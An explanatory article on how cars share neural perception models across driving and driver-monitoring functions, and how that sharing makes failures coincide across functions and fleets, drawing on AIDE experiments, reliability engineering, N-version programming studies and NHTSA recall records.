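# Shared perception models in cars and the risk of fleet-wide common failures

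## What does it mean for several driving functions to share one perception model?

Software in a modern car turns images from several cameras into information that other programs can use, such as the course of the lane, the distance to the next vehicle or the direction of the driver's gaze. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, now do much of this work. A shared perception model is a learned model, or part of one, that interprets camera or other sensor data for more than one vehicle function. Carmakers and suppliers have reason to use such models because computing power and labelled training data are expensive, and one network serving several functions needs less of both than separate networks would.

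Reuse also concentrates risk, because a weakness in the shared part can appear in several functions of one car at once and in every car that runs the same software. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components or vehicles fail because of one shared cause. For learned models, researchers worry about three such causes in particular. An adversarial input is an image or object that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in what that data means, that makes the model perform differently than it did in testing. How far any of these problems spreads depends on what the functions have in common, and "sharing" can refer to several different arrangements.

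### Three functions on one trip

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, driver assistance functions help a human who remains responsible for driving. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task itself within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that engineers designed it for. Driver monitoring works alongside both assistance and automated driving, sensing the driver's gaze, drowsiness or attention, usually through a cabin camera.

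A commuter's car might have automatic emergency braking, Level 2 driver assistance and driver monitoring. On the street outside her house she drives manually while emergency braking runs in the background. It has to detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles ahead and estimate how fast the gap to them is closing. On the motorway she switches on the Level 2 system, which combines lane centring and adaptive cruise control and has to locate the lane markings and the vehicle in front. She must still watch the road, and the cabin camera checks that she does. For this the car has to track her head, gaze and eyelids, and perhaps her hands.

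When traffic thickens, a Level 3 traffic-jam system takes over, and the commuter may stop watching the road and read her e-mail. The system therefore needs all the information that the assistance functions needed, and it must also detect debris, a motorcycle between the lanes, a police officer waving cars past, the edge of the drivable surface, and any sign that its own operating conditions are about to end. Driver monitoring now checks that she is awake and able to take the wheel when prompted, rather than that she is watching the road.

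Lane centring and the traffic-jam system both need the same lane markings from the same front camera, so running two separate lane networks seems wasteful. Driver monitoring is a less obvious candidate for sharing, because it processes images of a face at close range under cabin light, which have little in common with images of a motorway. It is also a safeguard for the assistance functions, since its warnings prompt an inattentive driver to take over when lane centring goes wrong. A single cause that degrades both would therefore remove the function and its safeguard at the same time.

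### From a camera frame to several outputs

The encoder, or backbone, is the part of a network that turns raw sensor data into internal features, and engineers share it more often than any other part. A head is the much smaller part that turns those features into one task's output, such as lane positions or gaze direction. *AIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of road and cabin video and a set of baseline networks, whose dimensions show how an image changes as it passes through them.

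An AIDE frame has 1920 by 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. The baseline networks shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels and process 64 frames at a time, so one short scene contains 9.6 million numbers. Successive layers of the encoder combine neighbouring values into edges, then shapes, then larger patterns, and finally reduce the whole scene to a list of 128 numbers. The network then mixes in similar lists from other inputs, and each head uses one layer to convert the result into a score for every possible answer. In the version that keeps the mixed list at 128 numbers, a head that chooses among three kinds of traffic has 387 adjustable values (128 weights and one offset for each answer), while the encoders have millions.

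The heads therefore depend heavily on the encoder, even though their outputs are separate. If the encoder gives a dark kerb and a dark shadow the same 128 numbers, no head can tell them apart, however it was trained.

Training ties the parts together further. For every task i the trainers compute a loss L_i, a number that grows as the answers get worse. The AIDE networks use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: a confident right answer at probability 0.9 costs 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. Joint training then minimises a weighted sum,

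L = Σ w_i L_i

in which the weights w_i set how much each task counts. To reduce L, the training program computes its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would raise L fastest, and moves the parameters a small step η the other way. For a head, only one term matters, because no other task's loss depends on that head's parameters. The shared parameters θ enter every loss, so their update contains every task:

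θ_new = θ − η (w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_n g_n), where g_i is the gradient of L_i with respect to θ.

To first order, that step changes the first task's own loss by −η (w_1 |g_1|² + w_2 g_1·g_2 + …). If g_1 and g_2 point in similar directions, training on the second task helps the first. If they point in opposing directions, g_1·g_2 is negative, and training on the second task makes the first improve less or even get worse. For example, suppose that for one shared parameter, lane detection has a gradient of +3 and gaze estimation has a gradient of −1. With equal weights of 1, the sum is +2, so the parameter goes down, lane detection improves and gaze estimation gets worse. If the gaze task's weight is raised to 4, the sum becomes −1, so the parameter goes up, gaze estimation improves and lane detection gets worse.

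In such a network, no part of the encoder serves only one function, so retraining it to meet a new gaze requirement can also change the lane output. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the encoder and adjusting only the gaze head, but this limits the gaze head to the features the encoder already produces.

### Five kinds of sharing

One encoder feeding many heads in the same car is the tightest coupling, because all the heads receive the same features at the same moment and a disturbance in one frame reaches all of them. This design is routine in research on road perception. In *UV-M^3TL*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one such network on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road images, to detect vehicles, mark the drivable area and trace lanes. For the drivable area, its average overlap with the correct answer was 93.4 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for PSPNet, an older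 network that did only that task.

A company can also install the same weights in a driver-assistance product and a driverless one. The two vehicles may have different sensors and different checks around the network, but the biggest difference is the consequence of a mistake. An attentive driver can correct a misreading in the assisted car, perhaps without anyone recording it, while the driverless car has no driver to do so. A long record of uneventful assisted driving is therefore weaker evidence that the driverless product is safe than the mileage suggests, because drivers' corrections account for part of that record.

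A pretrained base that different teams fine-tune separately is a looser form of sharing than either of these. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task. The copies start out identical and then diverge, and only testing can show how much of the original weakness survives. Pretraining is attractive because it can improve accuracy. Among the five simplest AIDE baselines, the one whose scene encoder was pretrained on Places365, a large set of photographs of places, recognised the traffic situation in 88.0 per cent of clips, compared with 83.7 per cent for the next best. Popular designs spread quickly in this way. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues on a general image benchmark, eleven of twenty entries used the same encoder design, ViT-Large. Using the same design is a weaker form of sharing than using the same weights, but the overlap shows how few starting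 points a field can settle on.

Two models can have no parameters in common and still share training data or automatic labels. For AIDE, for example, Yang and colleagues used two existing programs, MTCNN to find the driver's face in each frame and AlphaPose to locate the body, joints and hands. They filled in missing joints by interpolation and dropped the clips in which the detectors returned no result. Any network trained on these inputs inherits the errors of those two programs, whatever its architecture. It is also never trained on the faces and postures that the programs failed to find, which may well be the difficult ones.

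In the last arrangement, which is the simplest and probably the most consequential, identical copies of a model run across a fleet, or across several brands that buy from one supplier. Even with no connection between them, the copies produce the same output from the same input, so an object that causes an error in one car will cause the same error in the next. Ravi Kumar (2021) presents this arrangement as a design goal in *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis on work with the supplier Valeo. He trained a single distance-estimation model that adapts to each camera's geometry, showed it working on twelve fisheye cameras, and argued that Valeo could aim for one production model across millions of vehicles.

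Real products can combine these arrangements. For example, an encoder with several heads may have begun as a public pretrained base and now run in every car of a model range. Two unrelated networks that only share a processor can still fail at the same time, because they depend on the same power supply, memory and cooling. But sharing a processor does not give them the same learned weaknesses, so an image that causes an error in one will not necessarily affect the other.

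### Where road and cabin images meet

Most multi-task networks for driving monitor either the road or the driver. Combining the two in one model is recent, and nearly all the published experiments considered here use the AIDE dataset. Yang and colleagues recorded it on real roads with four synchronised cameras in a car, three facing the traffic and one facing the driver from the side. The drivers steered manually throughout and were not told to act distracted. The dataset contains 2,898 three-second clips, or about 2.4 hours of driving, with 521,640 frames across the four cameras. Twelve annotators labelled each clip by majority vote for four tasks: driver emotion (five classes), driver behaviour (seven, from normal driving to dozing off), traffic context (three) and the vehicle's own condition or behaviour (five).

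A group around Wenzhuo Liu at the Beijing Institute of Technology has built three models on this dataset. *MMTL-UniAD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was the first. The second, *TEM^3-Learning* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), is designed for speed, and UV-M3TL extends MMTL-UniAD. All three recognise the four AIDE conditions together. Whether they also use the same weights to process cabin and road images depends on the stage of the model.

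In the original AIDE baselines, the face crop and the body crop each have their own encoder, but the scene encoder receives the full cabin view merged with the three road views, so these four images appear to pass through one set of weights. MMTL-UniAD passes six images (front, left, right, cabin, face and body) through an encoder called MARNet, which compares each point with others in its row and column and then focuses on the regions that most resemble each other. The paper does not specify whether one copy of MARNet processes all six images or each view has its own. UV-M3TL refers to "modality-specific encoders", which suggests separate encoders but does not settle the question for six inputs that are all images. TEM3-Learning also forms separate road and cabin features before combining them, but does not specify whether the views share an encoder.

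After the encoders there is no doubt. MMTL-UniAD adds the road features and the cabin features together, passes the sum through common filters, and derives from it a set of values s between 0 and 1. The shared features are then s times the road features plus (1 − s) times the cabin features, and the model repeats the step to mix in the driver's hand and body positions. A second branch prepares features for each task separately. Every task finally blends the two:

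O_j = σ(w_j) · (shared features) + (1 − σ(w_j)) · (features for task j)

Here σ maps the learned number w_j to the range from 0 to 1, which sets each task's mix of common and private information. (The formula omits a small layer on each side.) Each task's "private" branch takes all eight feature lists as input, from the road, the cabin and the driver's joints, and amplifies or dampens them. It has no separate source of information. A corrupted road image can therefore reach the driver-behaviour output through either branch, even if the encoders turn out to be fully separate.

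It is less clear how much each output depends on the view from the other side of the windscreen. When Yang and colleagues removed the cabin view from one of their baselines, accuracy on driver emotion and driver behaviour fell by about two points each, while accuracy on traffic context hardly changed. They also found that a network given only the face and body crops did poorly on traffic context, with an F1 score of 59 (F1 is close to accuracy here). MMTL-UniAD reached 89 per cent on the same task from the same kinds of crops. It seems unlikely that a driver's face could indicate a traffic jam that reliably. The crops may include part of a window, or the model may recognise the drive itself, because Yang and colleagues split the clips at random without reserving any drivers for the test, so neighbouring clips from one recording can end up in both the training and test sets. Either way, the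 AIDE scores probably overstate how well a model would perform for a new driver in a new place.

### What joint training gains and loses

Liu and colleagues use "negative transfer" to mean that a joint model performs one or more tasks worse than separate models would, because the tasks require conflicting features. They expect it to be severe between driver tasks and road tasks, because their images and goals differ so much, and say this is why few earlier models had combined them. The figures below show the per cent correct on AIDE in the experiments on MMTL-UniAD and UV-M3TL.

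| Training | Driver emotion | Driver behaviour | Traffic context | Vehicle behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate single-task networks | 70.56 | 68.12 | 89.93 | 78.87 |
| MMTL-UniAD without the emotion task | – | 64.19 | 92.36 | 83.71 |
| MMTL-UniAD without the vehicle task | 74.62 | 67.24 | 89.03 | – |
| MMTL-UniAD, all four tasks | 76.67 | 73.61 | 93.91 | 85.00 |
| UV-M3TL without the emotion task | – | 67.88 | 95.15 | 83.90 |
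| UV-M3TL, driver tasks only | 73.41 | 69.29 | – | – |
| UV-M3TL, traffic and vehicle tasks only | – | – | 91.88 | 82.02 |
| UV-M3TL with simple joining of features, all four tasks | 68.99 | 67.14 | 88.43 | 79.57 |
| UV-M3TL, all four tasks | 77.39 | 73.82 | 96.57 | 87.07 |

The second row shows negative transfer. A network trained only to recognise driver behaviour does so correctly in 68.12 per cent of clips, compared with 64.19 per cent for MMTL-UniAD without the emotion task and 73.61 per cent with it. So the harm depends on which tasks are combined, and nobody could have predicted it from the list of tasks. Without the emotion task, UV-M3TL scores only a quarter of a point below the single-task network.

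The four-task model in the last row beats the single-task networks by between 5.7 and 8.2 points, but the comparison is not quite fair because it has the elaborate mixing stage described above, while they simply join their features end to end. With simple joining on both sides, the advantage disappears. The joint version averages 76.03 per cent in the UV-M3TL experiments and 76.96 in those on MMTL-UniAD, compared with 76.87 for the four separate networks. There is better evidence for sharing when the mixing stage is kept and only the tasks vary, as UV-M3TL trained on all four tasks beats versions of itself trained on two by four to five points. It seems that joint training on tasks inside and outside the car can help, provided that the model can select different features for each task.

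Some of these gaps are small for the amount of data. A fifth of AIDE is about 580 test clips, so one percentage point is about six clips, and a score near 75 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. UV-M3TL's lead over MMTL-UniAD on driver behaviour is roughly one clip. The gains of four to five points are harder to dismiss as chance, though they all come from one research group. Yang and colleagues, using plainer networks, found weaker and more mixed effects. Leaving out the driver-behaviour task lowered traffic-context scores by 2.9 points on average, while leaving out the emotion task slightly raised them in one of the three set-ups.

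Designers can also act on the weights w_i in the joint loss. MMTL-UniAD sets them all equal. Yang and colleagues adjust them after every pass through the training data, and UV-M3TL computes for each task the ratio r of one recent loss to the one before. A ratio near 1 means that the task has stopped improving, and the model gives it more weight:

w_j = N · exp(r_j / T) / Σ exp(r_l / T), with N = 4 tasks and T = 2.

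Suppose one task is stuck at r = 1 and the other three are improving at r = 0.8. The stuck task gets a weight of 1.08 and the others 0.97. This weighting raised UV-M3TL's average accuracy only slightly, from 83.21 to 83.53 per cent. Adding a loss term that penalises overlap between the shared features and each task's own features raised it to 83.71. By comparison, the mixing stage had added more than seven points.

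All of this work aims to improve average accuracy on ordinary clips. Removing negative transfer stops the tasks from reducing each other's accuracy, but they still depend on the same model. The risk of common-cause failure depends on how often two outputs are wrong on the same clip, which cannot be worked out from each task's accuracy alone.

### What sharing saves

Engineers share an encoder mainly because it accounts for most of the computation. As an illustration, if an encoder takes nine units of work and a head takes one, four separate networks need 40 units per frame, while one encoder with four heads needs 13. A car's processor has fixed limits on memory, power and heat, so several full networks may not fit. Ravi Kumar gives this bottleneck as the reason for sharing the early layers between tasks.

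Published measurements support the general point only indirectly. TEM3-Learning has 5.99 million parameters and processes 142 frames per second, while a four-task network with standard ResNet-18 encoders has 108 million and processes 57. Both networks perform all four tasks, so the comparison does not show how large or fast four single-task versions of TEM3-Learning would be. The gain comes from a more compact encoder and from processing similar views jointly. Liu and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, so the results are a poor guide to speed in a car. They also tested a stage that keeps tasks from disturbing each other by letting each one weight the road, cabin and joint features for itself. It added 0.26 million parameters and reduced the speed from 159 to 142 frames per second, but raised average accuracy by five points.

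Sharing a model also helps with data and maintenance. A task with few labelled examples can benefit from features learned for a task with more, and the supplier has only one training pipeline to maintain. Ravi Kumar reports that his single model for twelve cameras matched the results of models specialised for individual cameras. Using one model instead of twelve leaves eleven fewer to train, test and update.

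### How far production cars share

Research prototypes show what is possible but are poor evidence of what production cars use. The closest thing to an inside account again comes from Ravi Kumar. His six-task network for Valeo's surround-view cameras covers the area up to about ten metres around the car, and its outputs include distance, moving objects, other road users and dirt on the lens. It ran on an Nvidia Jetson AGX, an embedded computer, and a later study of adversarial attacks also used it. Kumar reports that his training framework helped to win next-generation projects at Valeo, which makes it credible that a large supplier intended to sell shared encoders. However, his account is one engineer's description from 2021 and does not establish which cars, if any, carry the network. The network also does not monitor the driver, since all its cameras face outwards.

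Neither this thesis nor the work on AIDE establishes how much any product from Tesla, Mobileye, Nvidia, Wayve, Waymo or the Chinese suppliers shares between its driving functions. The question has to be answered separately for each company and each software version, because an update can split an encoder or merge two. Marketing terms are of little help, because a "unified platform" may mean one encoder with many heads, several unrelated networks on one chip, or only a common set of development tools. The useful documents are technical ones that state, for every function, which encoder it uses, where that encoder's weights came from, which data and labelling programs were used to train it, and which processor it runs on.

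Guesses about which functions share a model are most likely to be wrong for cabin monitoring. There are reasons to expect a separate network in many cars: cabin cameras often use infrared light to work at night, the image shows one face at a known distance, and the monitoring system may come from a different supplier than the driving software. But a carmaker that runs everything on one central computer has some incentive to merge the networks. A separate network would rule out shared weights in that car, but it could still have the same pretrained base as another network in the vehicle, or the same face detector in its labelling process. A diagram of the car's computers would not show either connection.

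## Why does sharing a model make failures coincide?

UV-M3TL, the four-task network that Liu and colleagues trained on the AIDE dataset, gets driver behaviour wrong in about 26 per cent of test clips and vehicle behaviour wrong in about 13 per cent. If the two errors were independent, they would occur together in about 3.4 per cent of clips. But the same accuracies are also consistent with the errors never occurring together, or with their doing so in about 13 per cent of clips. How often they coincide matters most where one function is the safeguard for another, as driver monitoring is for lane centring.

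### Two functions that miss together

Suppose that lane centring and driver monitoring each miss something important with probability p in a given situation. Let A be 1 if lane centring misses and 0 if it does not, and let B be the same for driver monitoring. Both have mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their correlation r is their covariance, E[AB] − p², divided by that variance. The product AB equals 1 only when both functions miss, so E[AB] is the probability of a joint miss. Rearranging gives

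P(both miss) = p² + r p(1 − p)

The first term is the rate of coincidence for unrelated misses, and the second is the additional rate from shared causes. With invented values of p = 0.001 and r = 0, both functions miss in 1 situation in a million. With r = 0.05, they both miss in about 51 in a million. A correlation of 0.05, which most statisticians would call weak, multiplies joint misses by about fifty because p² is so small. Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that driver monitoring misses when lane centring has missed. That chance rises from 0.1 per cent at r = 0 to 5.1 per cent at r = 0.05.

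Misses can be correlated even if neither function affects the other. Suppose 98 per cent of scenes are so easy that neither function ever misses, and in the other 2 per cent each misses with probability 0.05, independently of the other. Each function then misses in 1 scene in 1,000 overall, but both miss in 0.02 × 0.05² of all scenes, or 50 in a million, which corresponds to r = 0.049. The whole correlation arises because the same scenes are hard for both functions. If each had its own 2 per cent of hard scenes, unrelated to the other's, joint misses would fall to 1 in a million. Two heads on one encoder are likely to have many hard scenes in common.

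*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a learning-theory paper, gives a more general version for models built on one pretrained backbone. Let q be the probability that a model fine-tuned on a particular backbone gets a given input wrong. Before the backbone is trained, q is uncertain because only some backbones will have a blind spot for that input. If k models share one backbone and each is fine-tuned independently, the probability that all of them err is the average of q^k over possible backbones. With k separate backbones, it is (average of q)^k. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, the first probability is at least as large as the second. The gap widens as k grows. For the hard scenes above, this means that adding a third function as a backup cuts the rate of total failure by a factor of 20, when the designer might have counted on 1,000. The paper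 adds that rerunning the fine-tuning stage alone cannot generally repair a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers had to deal with coinciding failures long before cars used neural networks, especially in nuclear plants, where several pumps or generators back each other up. The simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its handbook for assessing risk at reactors. The model splits the total failure probability Q of one component into an individual part and a common part:

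Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

A common-cause event disables every component in the group at once, so for two components the probability of losing both is roughly βQ + ((1 − β)Q)². With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this is 50.9 in a million, practically the same as in the first example. When failures are rare and there are only two functions, β and r are practically interchangeable.

The beta-factor model becomes crude with three or more components, because it allows only for the failure of one component or of the whole group. A dirty windscreen, for example, might disable lane centring and emergency braking but not the cabin camera. The NRC's own plant models instead use alpha factors, the shares of recorded failure events that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Its handbook still accepts the beta factor where data on common causes are limited or missing. That is probably the case for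 perception models, since calculating alpha factors for a car would require a log of every function's misses on the same scenes.

One of the handbook's cases closely resembles a shared encoder. In 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The pumps had different drives but shared the same weak part. The NRC advises its analysts not to model such shared subcomponents explicitly, because there are too few data, and to treat them as an uncertainty that could make the calculated risk too low.

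Physical distance seems to weaken common causes of failure in reactors, but it would be risky to assume the same of cars. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 per cent involved similar components in different reactor units. The reactor industry's standard lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as the factors that couple failures. Two cars in different cities have different weather and traffic, but if they run the same software version, their perception models have the same design and identical weights.

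### A fleet on a bad day

For a whole fleet, the question becomes how many cars fail in the same period. Let each of N cars fail on a given day with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances, N p(1 − p), plus a covariance of r p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cars. Together these give

Var = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

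In another invented example, N = 1,000, p = 0.001 and r = 0.01. The expected number of failures is Np = 1 per day whatever the value of r, because averages add up the same way whether or not the events are related. But the standard deviation rises from about 1.0 when r = 0 to about 3.3 when r = 0.01.

A fleet with no failures on ten days out of eleven and about eleven failures on the other day would fit these numbers. A fleet whose cars fail independently would quite often have one or two failures in a day, but almost never eleven (the chance is about one in a hundred million). Both fleets have the same crash rate per car and per kilometre, so a regulator who sees only these rates or annual totals cannot tell them apart.

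A larger fleet does not smooth this out. With a million cars and the same p and r, the expected number of failures is 1,000 a day. The standard deviation is about 32 if the cars fail independently and about 3,160 if they do not. Insurers can usually rely on large numbers to make losses predictable, which works only if the losses are mostly unrelated.

Correlation also makes a safety record less informative. Observing the 1,000 correlated cars for a day gives about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as observing 91 independent ones, since 1,000 divided by 1 + 999 × 0.01 is 91. If there are ten quiet days for every bad one, a ten-day trial has a 39 per cent chance of recording no failures, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for the independent fleet. A clean trial is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a fleet with a shared weakness, and the trial may not reveal that weakness.

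### Separately written programs can fail together too

The best-known test of the assumption that separate development makes r zero concerns ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method's expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

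Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested on several million.

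Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic for independence was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university does not explain the result. For example, all 323 failures of one Virginia program occurred in cases where a particular Irvine program also failed.

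Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered the angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same error, like the hard scenes in the earlier example.

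The counts also give a rough value of 0.02 for the correlation r. Averaged over all pairs, two programs failed together in about 13 cases per million, compared with 0.4 if their failures had been independent. The programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside university, so this value should be applied to industrial software with caution, and to neural networks with even more. Knight and Leveson limited the result to the problem they had used. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. The original paper claimed only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that the method is useless.

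Among learned models, the clearest evidence of shared errors comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in a set of 349 models and 60 per cent in a second set of 71, roughly double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher for pairs from the same company or with the same architecture. These percentages describe which mistake two models make once both are wrong, so they are not values of r, which measures how often both are wrong. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same tendency with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

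*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that correlated errors were less widespread among image classifiers than among language models, so vision models may behave differently. It also found that when the foundation model beneath several fine-tuned text classifiers changed, their error rates on different datasets tended to rise and fall together. The choice of base model can therefore affect several tasks at once, but none of these three papers measured how often a lane detector and a gaze estimator that share an encoder fail at the same time.

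### When a better model makes the group worse

A monoculture is a field of identical plants, which a single disease can wipe out. Computer security researchers have long compared networks of identical machines to monocultures. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an event that makes every copy fail at once.

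In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm hires the next person on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. With an independent ranking, it would have reassessed the remaining candidates. The theorem assumes that, given equal accuracy, the second firm does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of the first firm's, and that it also does better when the first firm chooses less accurately. Then, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people in total if both refused it.

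The losses in their worked examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire is about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it, and another example gives a loss of about 4 per cent. The loss disappears under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, with fifteen candidates, copying the competitor's ranking is better than using an equally accurate independent one. Sharing the algorithm is also better for both firms if it is much more accurate than their evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later bounded the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

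Cars do not compete for candidates, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the incentive it describes probably does. A team responsible for lane centring will choose the shared encoder if it improves lane centring, and the driver-monitoring team will reason the same way. Each choice is correct by the team's own measure, but joint misses appear in neither team's results unless the carmaker makes someone responsible for counting them.

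### The case for sharing

An engineer could still prefer a shared model despite this arithmetic. A model trained on more data and more tasks may be more accurate at every task, as UV-M3TL was when it was trained on four tasks instead of two. Engineers also tend to find a shared flaw sooner. If a flaw causes one failure per million hours of driving and 100,000 cars run the same model, the first failure comes after about ten hours on average, and a single repair then protects every car. If the fleet is split evenly among ten models, each with a similar flaw, the first failure in each group of 10,000 cars comes after about 100 hours on average, and the company has to make ten repairs.

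The table compares two invented designs. The separate models miss twice as often as the shared one, but their misses are unrelated.

| Per million situations | Separate models (p = 0.002, r = 0) | Shared model (p = 0.001, r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by lane centring | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses by driver monitoring | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Situations with at least one miss | 3,996 | 1,949 |
| Situations in which both miss | 4 | 51 |

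The shared model is better for each function alone and halves the number of situations in which anything goes wrong. It is worse only for joint misses, which are almost thirteen times as frequent. For joint misses to be less frequent too, the correlation would have to be below about 0.003.

Which design is safer depends on how much harm a joint miss does. If it does less than about 45 times the harm of a single miss, the shared model causes less harm in total. The ratio could easily be lower than that for two functions that are each dangerous when they miss, such as detecting cyclists and detecting red lights. With lane centring and driver monitoring, however, an attentive driver corrects most lane errors, and failing to detect a driver's glance at a phone is harmless while the car stays in its lane. Almost all of the harm then comes from both functions missing at once, so the separate models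 are safer despite being less accurate.

Assuming r = 0 favors the separate models, however. If their misses had a correlation of 0.02, as in the Knight and Leveson experiment, both would miss in 44 situations per million, close to the shared model's 51. Above a correlation of about 0.024, the shared model would be better on every row. The argument against sharing therefore depends on how different the separate models are, and two networks trained on the same images with the same automatic labels may not differ much.

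The repair argument is strong for flaws that appear in one car at a time. It is weaker when a single event affects many cars within minutes, as has happened in robotaxi outages, because the damage occurs before anyone can write the repair.

### Which number belongs to which safety argument

Some safety arguments depend mainly on p. One is "positive risk balance", which the motor industry often uses to test whether automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it as the main criterion that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise used in public. They object that a fair human baseline is hard to find and that passing the test does not guarantee the absence of unreasonable risk. A shared model with a lower p improves the average, and correlation between cars affects only how far one can trust the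 estimate of that average.

Anyone arguing that one function backs up another needs to know the probability that both miss at once. Multiplying the miss rates from separate test reports gives that probability only when r is zero, and with the numbers used here it would understate the risk by a factor of about fifty. This error can go unnoticed under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. As Koopman and Widen point out, the standard does not explicitly require companies to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards relate to each other, and in practice companies tend to assess hazards one at a time.

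The variance across the fleet matters more than either of these to a city that wants to know whether its roads and emergency services can cope with a failure. Eleven cars that stop on the same evening near the same hospital can delay ambulances, while the same number of stops spread over eleven days is a nuisance. Variance is still only a summary, and a city would do better to ask how many vehicles could stop at once and where.

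Both r values must be estimated, and testing can do this only if joint misses are not too rare. A trial of 100,000 situations could distinguish a joint-miss rate of 51 in a million from a rate of 1 in a million, because it would show about five joint misses at the first rate and probably none at the second. Such a trial is too small for the much lower rates that life-critical systems require. To show with 95 per cent confidence that joint misses occur less than once in a billion situations, a company would need to test about three billion situations without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion for separately written programs at NASA. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence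 are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

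## What have real fleet-wide failures shown?

Testing cannot measure very rare joint misses, but there is a record of faults shared by whole fleets already on the road. Much of it comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can later close or upgrade to an engineering analysis, and it publishes a summary at each step. When a company recalls vehicles, it files a report with NHTSA on the fault, the number of vehicles and the remedy. The company writes this report itself, so it is good evidence that the fault exists but weaker evidence of its cause. Both kinds of document mostly describe what the cars did and seldom identify the network responsible.

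### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's recall report (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), and nobody was hurt.

Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This interim remedy reached all 3,791 affected vehicles, and four days later the company's safety board decided on a recall. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

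The driverless car that ended up in deep water had detected the water but wrongly decided to slow down without stopping. Someone who knew only the outcome would probably guess that the sensors had missed the flood, and would retrain the perception model on more images of flooded streets. That might have achieved little. Perception may still have contributed, since "potentially" impassable water is an uncertain reading and a better estimate of depth might have led to a different decision.

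It therefore helps to sort failures by origin. In a perception failure, the software misreads or misses something around the car. In a planning failure, the software perceives its surroundings well enough but chooses the wrong action. Communication failures happen when cars lose contact with the servers or remote staff they rely on. Operating-rule failures come from the company's decisions about where, when and under what procedures its cars drive, which can be wrong even if the software works as designed. One event can have several origins.

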